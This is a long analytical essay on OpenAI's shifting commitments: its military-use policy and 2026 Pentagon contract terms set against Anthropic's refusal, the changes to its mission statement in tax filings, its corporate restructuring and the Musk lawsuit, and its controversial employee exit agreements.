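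Felix gave a second reason in a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The two reasons are compatible, but the second explains the deletion far better, because a ban on military use would have been an obvious obstacle to working with DARPA.

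Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of such models, told The Intercept that the new policy seemed to emphasise legality over safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons, narrowly defined. Both readings foreshadowed the 2026 dispute over whether a company should accept every lawful use.

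OpenAI's military work grew slowly at first. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described the US military's use of generative AI as mostly small projects and tests. OpenAI later signed a contract with US Cyber Command. Poulson, a journalist who covers military technology, explained that the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not have to appear in the government's public spending database. OpenAI's policy page showed that military work was now possible, but not how much of it there was. In July 2025 OpenAI was one of the four companies with a $200 million contract, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

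### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

Anthropic was the first of these companies to put its models on classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such language by 27 February. These details come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

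Anthropic, which rewrote its safety framework that same week, refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each exception. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but today's models were too unreliable to run them. Better models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

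Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic was still talking to the Pentagon on Friday 27 February, the day of the deadline. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that new wording received overnight came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". That day President Donald Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and the administration said it was labelling the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, but hours later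 he announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

OpenAI defended the deal on Saturday by publishing part of the contract and declaring three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That night, while taking public questions on X, Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said OpenAI had hurried in order to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry.

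Many OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. One of them, Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models in line with human intentions, accused OpenAI of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing". Some users started a campaign to leave ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Critics noticed that the published wording did not mention purchased data, which had reportedly been one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks.

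On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced additional terms on surveillance. In an internal memo that reached social media, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and had been trying to de-escalate, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He apologised for the speed of the deal and how it looked, but did not concede that the original terms were inadequate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and said the first wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

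Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not yet signed it. Hegseth made the formal finding against Anthropic the same day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court and got conflicting rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Whatever the final outcome, Anthropic lost enough by refusing that its refusal was more than talk, although it also gained customers and goodwill.

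### The original and the added wording

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the first extract from the contract and the terms of 2 March, which OpenAI described as additional language rather than a replacement.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | No change |
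| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws", the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" personal information |
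| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work must follow named laws and have a "defined foreign intelligence purpose" | No published clause. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use its services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

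The additions strengthen the original text, which barred only "unconstrained" monitoring and so implied that some constrained monitoring was acceptable. The new clause covers domestic surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance. The new terms also explicitly mention purchased data, which Amodei had described as a gap. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new terms "a significant improvement" on surveillance but pointed out that they don't address autonomous weapons.

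### What "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave open

Suppose a Pentagon analyst looking for foreign spies asks the model to use location records bought from a data broker to find which phones visited an embassy in Washington last month. Most of the phones belong to Americans, and the model now has a list of where they went. The Pentagon could argue that nobody "intentionally" used the system for domestic surveillance, because the Americans were not the targets. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and the US government has long maintained that it is legal.

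The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) compares the word "intentionally" with an answer that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, gave the Senate in March 2013. When asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, Clapper said it did not, then added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely did. The word "deliberate" in OpenAI's second new clause leaves the same loophole as "intentionally", and the published text doesn't define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring".

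Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count a model's building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance." Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but readers can check his point against the published clauses, which contain no definition that would settle the question.

"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban is firm and the listed laws support it. It could also mean that the contract forbids surveillance only where those laws already do, in which case the ban adds very little and Amodei's complaint that the law permits too much still applies. The clause on purchased data counts against the second reading. The government can legally buy much of this data, so under that reading the clause would forbid almost nothing, and courts usually try to read a contract so that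 every clause has some effect. But this clause records only what the Pentagon "understands" the limit to mean, and it covers only "deliberate" tracking.

OpenAI responded to some of this, saying in part that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules later. Bullock thought the contract did seem to hold the Pentagon to current surveillance law, but disagreed about weapons, because the Pentagon can change its own policies and the published text didn't oblige it to keep the present ones. The wording in the table supports Bullock, since it refers to whatever Pentagon policy "requires" and gives no date. The extract does cite a dated directive, but in a sentence about testing autonomous systems.

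OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, place security-cleared engineers with the government, and use *classifiers*, programs that check requests and block those that cross a red line. Classifiers can block a request whatever the user intends, so they address part of the objection to "intentionally". OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

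Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything" and that Anthropic had depended on them because its classified models had reduced safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much of contract wording because the Pentagon would always have some freedom to interpret it.

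These controls work only if they detect forbidden uses. A classifier might label the request about the embassy as ordinary counterintelligence, and nobody outside OpenAI can test how the classifier is set up. OpenAI also argued that running models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device itself. That seems right for a drone with no connection, but a connected weapon might take its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers, its engineers and the contract.

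OpenAI's statements about purchased data were hard to reconcile. Over the weekend Mulligan said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but added that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Asked on X whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse such data at scale, Mulligan replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. OpenAI then added a clause about purchased data.

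The public also has only OpenAI's word that the contract excludes intelligence agencies. Mulligan said the exclusion covered the NSA and two other agencies, which could use the tools only if the contract were changed. Carson did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." OpenAI has said government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract because the contract concerns a classified system.

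### The contract papers released in September 2026

The Intercept later obtained, through a lawsuit, a version of the contract dated 27 February, the day of the original deal. It allows OpenAI to place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run military operations. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which might show how far OpenAI can check what the Pentagon does.

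Another released document, an update called P00003, described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that both sides had agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. If the phrase had been in force, it would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. A spokesperson told The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the document was an early Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording.

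The government's account changed as reporters asked about the document. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released papers was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon now says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

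The denials may well be true, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. But the government had not supplied the correct one when The Intercept published its story, and the text under the "Mission Models" heading in the 27 February contract is blacked out. At the least, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused.

The released contract predates the 2 March terms, so it cannot be used to confirm them. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but neither side had published a complete copy.

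### A deletion, an edit and an amendment

OpenAI's second email about its unannounced 2024 edit explained more than Google did when it removed its pledge. The email named the kind of work OpenAI wanted to do and gave an example, while Google never said which promise it was withdrawing. Google's removal otherwise looks like the most open of the three changes, because the company announced new principles, volunteered its reasons at once and left the old list online. OpenAI gave the useful part of its explanation only under questioning, and it might never have given a reason for the deletion if The Intercept had not been watching that line of the policy.

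Criticism did not bring back Google's pledge or OpenAI's ban, but in 2026 it led OpenAI to adopt stronger wording within three days. One reason for the difference may be that OpenAI was losing users and facing open dissent from staff just after Anthropic, a rival, had refused similar terms. Anthropic's refusal also gave critics something specific to ask for, a limit on purchased data, which OpenAI could add without giving up the contract. Restoring the ban on "military and warfare" would have meant giving up the work altogether.

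Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy page, but they can read only the sentences of the amended contract that OpenAI chose to publish. If the signed text matches those sentences, it should be harder to undo than either of the earlier rules, because changing a contract normally takes the agreement of both sides, while Google and OpenAI could each rewrite their own websites at any time. The two sides could still agree to weaken the contract, and the public might not find out.

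## OpenAI's mission statement and corporate structure

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and most US charities must describe their mission every year on a form that the Internal Revenue Service makes public. In its filing for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans openly and work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 contains neither statement and doesn't mention safety. Over the same years, OpenAI grew from a laboratory funded by donations into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it repeatedly changed its explanation of who should control it and why.

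### The mission in nine tax filings

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) presents the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings as a version history. The programmer Simon Willison copied each year's text from ProPublica's free database of nonprofits' tax forms, then had Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, load it into git, a system for tracking changes to code. Git normally records when somebody saved each version, so Claude Code assigned fake dates to put the filings in order. The resulting web page shows the words added and removed in each edit.

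| Tax year | Mission text in the filing |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI's goal is to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely, and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2018 and 2019 | The sentence about working with a larger community and sharing plans openly is gone |
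| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission is now to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence". Instead of helping the world build safe AI, OpenAI aims to "develop and responsibly deploy" it |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI is now to be AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces everything: the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

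OpenAI made some of these edits after it had already done what they described. For example, it built its first product in 2020 and had begun deploying AI before it added the line about doing so responsibly.

OpenAI has since given a reason for retreating from openness, but not for dropping the promise to share plans from its 2018 tax filing. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, report that the company argued it removed "open source" from its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets its purpose, to avoid speeding up competitors. KTVU dates that removal to 2022, four years after the change to the tax filing.

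*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also compares the filings. It lists six versions, which means five changes rather than six. It also states that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but the word was only in those for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" was in all eight filings before the last one, so OpenAI did remove every reference to safety in 2024.

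### Whether the last filing changed the mission

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice that OpenAI's mission statement no longer included "safely", according to Gioino. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his argument that the edits signalled that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". The timing seemed to fit his argument, since OpenAI filed the form in late 2025, around the time it completed a restructuring to attract investors, and several plaintiffs were suing it over deaths and psychological harm that they blamed on its products. Ebrahim also cited a report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

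But OpenAI had been using almost the same sentence for more than seven years. In April 2018, it published its Charter, which sets out the principles it uses to pursue its mission, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A copy of the Charter page from November 2022 has the same wording, so the mission on OpenAI's website did not include "safely" in the year OpenAI added the word to its tax filing.

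OpenAI's certificate of incorporation matters more than its tax filings because it sets the nonprofit's legal purpose, which a tax form only describes. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI staff, quotes the certificate as amended on 23 April 2020, which also gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The 2024 filing therefore brought the tax form into line with OpenAI's legal purpose and its website. The restructuring may well have prompted the change, since the company had just agreed with California's attorney general that its new business would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

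This weakens Ebrahim's reading but does not rule it out. OpenAI had rewritten the tax wording in 2021 and added "safely" in 2022, so it was not just a forgotten leftover. OpenAI could also have copied existing wording that mentioned safety. The Charter's next sentence says that the company will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI (2019) gave the mission in a single sentence that ended with "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", but the company used only the first half of that sentence in its 2024 filing.

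OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change to its tax form. Gioino presents as OpenAI's response a passage in which the company said it had "rephrased our mission" and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But that passage describes a 2019 rewording and comes from a December 2024 post about the company's structure, almost a year before the filing became public. It explains where the sentence came from, but not why OpenAI kept different wording on its tax forms for years and then dropped it.

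OpenAI has also worded its mission differently for different audiences. In May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that the nonprofit's mission was "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". In April 2025, OpenAI told the court in Musk's case that its "one mission" since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. A month later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity". The 2016 filing does not mention AGI, so the claim to have had one mission since 2015 is true only if "mission" means a general aim.

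Outsiders may learn more from the removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from OpenAI's mission statement than from the removal of "safely". OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return in its filings through 2023, four years after it first took on investors. It could defend the phrase while its investors' contracts put the mission ahead of their returns. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, directors must weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions, so the phrase would have been hard to defend.

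A mission statement can't settle whether OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, because that is a question about its conduct. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that this had not been his experience and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. Kolter is hardly neutral, but Ebrahim also offers little evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

### Public and private reasons for taking investors

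OpenAI originally argued that it would make better decisions as a nonprofit because it would owe nobody a profit. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company said that being "free from financial obligations" would help it focus on "a positive human impact". The letter also quotes Altman as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

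In the same year, OpenAI's leaders were privately discussing whether to create a for-profit company, as evidence from Musk's lawsuit shows. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes an August 2017 entry in which Brockman weighed money against the mission.

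Fortune (2026) reports that in September Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they could not say they were committed to this, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

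Altman testified about these talks that he and Musk had agreed OpenAI needed more money for computing power, but that Musk wanted total control of any for-profit company and at one point suggested taking 90 per cent of the shares. Altman was "extremely uncomfortable" with this because OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would create a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, saying it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by Brockman and Sutskever from the same day, gave the same reason. The nonprofit's board would control the company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

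The need for money was a real reason. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had raised $137 million in cash donations and had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take around $10 billion. Altman's account also places this need in the 2017 talks, well before OpenAI gave it as a public reason. The announcement left out the struggle over control. In it, OpenAI said only that Musk had left the board in February 2018 and thanked him for "all his past help". It did mention that employees would get "startup-like equity", so readers could tell that staff might become rich, but not that Brockman had been thinking about a billion dollars.

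It is less clear how much Brockman's notes prove. He could have wanted to be rich and also believed that OpenAI needed investors. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and published notes of Musk discussing a for-profit structure in 2017. Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). That testimony is hard to reconcile with the assurances of 6 November, unless he saw a difference between describing a plan and making a promise.

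The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted Greg Brockman's notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. She thought they could be read in several ways, some perhaps innocent and one that would support a claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" two weeks into the trial. At the least, the notes show that Brockman recognised in November 2017 that an assurance about the nonprofit might soon be false.

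### The plan to end nonprofit control

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves", but that it might update its structure "as the world changes". Altman still defended that structure to Congress in May 2023, listing nonprofit control and the profit caps among the features that kept the company focused on its mission.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new company would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control.

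OpenAI's main reason was again capital. Investors, it wrote, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It did not mention that investors who had put in $6.6 billion that autumn could treat the money as debt if OpenAI failed to convert, a condition that Ebrahim describes. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019 it had presented this as a strength, when investors and staff had to sign agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

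OpenAI probably did need more capital, because its rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. That need made the old safeguards harder to keep, but it doesn't show that they had stopped protecting the mission. A promise not to build flood defences similarly becomes harder to keep once people have built houses on the floodplain.

Former staff objected quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned of "red flags" and worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the business free to become a "normal company". In April 2025 the coalition Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. The coalition also wanted OpenAI to explain why safeguards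 that Altman had called important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general probably had the most influence, since they supervise charities and could have gone to court. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, the post announcing the final structure, that the company had made "several changes as a result of" its discussions with the two offices. Former employees and a coalition of California nonprofits had also campaigned against the plan.

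OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in charge to guard against a hostile takeover by Musk. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering giving the nonprofit's board special powers to fend one off. The report came two months before the open letter, so public pressure can't fully explain why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge.

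The reversal did not satisfy the coalition. In a second letter, in May, Not for Private Gain argued that the nonprofit could keep formal control while the new company's directors had no duty to put the mission first. They would have that duty only if OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

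| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The new company, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors |
| Mission or investors first | Mission | Directors balance the two | Mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Investors' profits | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No mention of caps | No caps |
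| Control of AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | No mention | No special right for the nonprofit |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions under which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware obtained similar conditions. On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board.

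Ebrahim doubts that anyone can hold the two boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. The rule is somewhat circular, because it requires directors to consider only that mission on safety questions. The committee's power to stop a release is more definite. The company must also publish the Charter, which refers to "safe and beneficial AGI", as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. However, Not for Private Gain points out that the Charter isn't part of the company's certificate of incorporation. The Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead, may therefore not legally bind the company.

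The nonprofit kept only 26 per cent of the shares, but it alone appoints the company's directors. Ebrahim's further argument, that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, therefore confuses ownership with control. Other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A bigger weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

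Not for Private Gain described the result as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. Its main objection was that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI, which it said had been the purpose of the arrangement.

The memorandum makes the mission harder to change quietly than the wording on the tax form, which had no comparable safeguard. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission. The attorney general has no explicit veto but can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal. A California court can settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent.

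### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject Musk's claims before trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce, that nobody had misled him, and that he had sued too late. The judge let the case proceed. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began, leaving only his claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves.

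At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Molo suggested that OpenAI could have relied on donations, since Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that nothing else he could have done would have put well over $200 billion into a nonprofit. In 2019, OpenAI had justified the business as a way to pay for building AGI safely. Altman now also defended it by pointing to the size of the charity it had produced, which was a new emphasis.

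On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for only two hours. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that Musk knew about and supported plans for a for-profit company years earlier, and sued only once OpenAI had become a serious competitor to his company, xAI.

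The jurors decided only the question about the deadline, not whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on the appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

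## OpenAI's exit agreements: an explanation tested against documents

OpenAI's exit agreements, the documents it gave departing employees to sign, became public in May 2024 because former employees passed them to a reporter, not through Musk's lawsuit, as Brockman's journal did. OpenAI and its executives explained the agreements several times within a week, and readers can check much of what they said against the leaked documents.

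The agreements included a *non-disparagement* clause, in which departing employees promised not to criticise OpenAI. They tied this promise to *vested equity*, the stake in the company that employees had already earned by working there long enough. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, and its staff often expected to earn more from equity than from their salaries.

### From the first report to Altman's apology

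On Friday 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox (2024) reported that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

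Altman was more forthcoming in a post on X on Saturday afternoon, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not, but acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs". He wrote that no OpenAI document should have contained the provision, that he was embarrassed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said OpenAI was already changing the wording, and invited worried former staff to contact him.

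In Benoit's terms, Altman apologised, promised a fix and partly evaded responsibility by pleading ignorance. His post also supported Piper's sources. If OpenAI's papers had threatened people with losing their equity, his promise not to take it was a change for anyone who had received the papers.

### The documents published on 22 May

Vox published many of the papers the following Wednesday. It also quoted a leaked message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team "did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for not catching it sooner. Vox compared these apologies with the signatures on the papers, in a passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes.

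| What OpenAI or its executives said | The document that bears on it | What the document shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would not cancel vested equity if people declined to sign (company statement, 17 May) | A separation letter for departing staff | They had to sign a release of claims "within 60 days" to keep their vested units |
| "i did not know this was happening" (Altman, 18 May) | Incorporation papers for the holding company that handles staff equity, dated 10 April 2023 | Altman signed them, and several passages gave the company broad power to take back former staff's equity or stop them selling it |
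| The team caught the provision about a month ago (Kwon's message) | The same separation letter | Kwon had signed it, along with Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of staff |
| OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (company and Altman) | None | None of the papers Vox described records a cancellation |

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. The agreement OpenAI gave former staff to sign, which its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed, also included a promise of silence. In return for both promises, they received only equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

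OpenAI may well be right that it never carried out the threat. But that doesn't show that the clause was harmless, because the threat could have kept people quiet for five years without anyone losing a unit.

### What Altman's signature can't settle

Altman signed the incorporation papers, so he approved them at least formally, but he may not have read the passages on equity or known how OpenAI was using them when people left.

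A charitable explanation is that Altman missed the clause. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and a clause is easy to miss in a holding company's founding papers. The word "this" in his apology is also ambiguous. He may have meant that he didn't know OpenAI was telling people they would lose their equity, rather than that he didn't know the company had the legal power to take it. The April 2023 papers concern only the power. Kwon's message fits this reading too, since it suggests that OpenAI found the problem before Vox did.

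Gizmodo was less charitable, arguing that the papers suggest Altman did know. The power appeared in several passages, which looks more like deliberate design than a drafting error, and equity is important at a company that pays its staff largely in it. Kwon's position is more awkward than Altman's because the separation letter stated the condition plainly.

Kwon's message also makes the company's first statement look worse. If the team caught the provision in April, someone at OpenAI knew on 17 May that the exit papers contradicted what the company was telling Vox. The spokesperson may not have known, but the reply "This statement reflects reality" was at best very incomplete.

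In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, with a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Fortune (2025), Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the company's exit practices. The declaration is an insider's account, but Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a rival.

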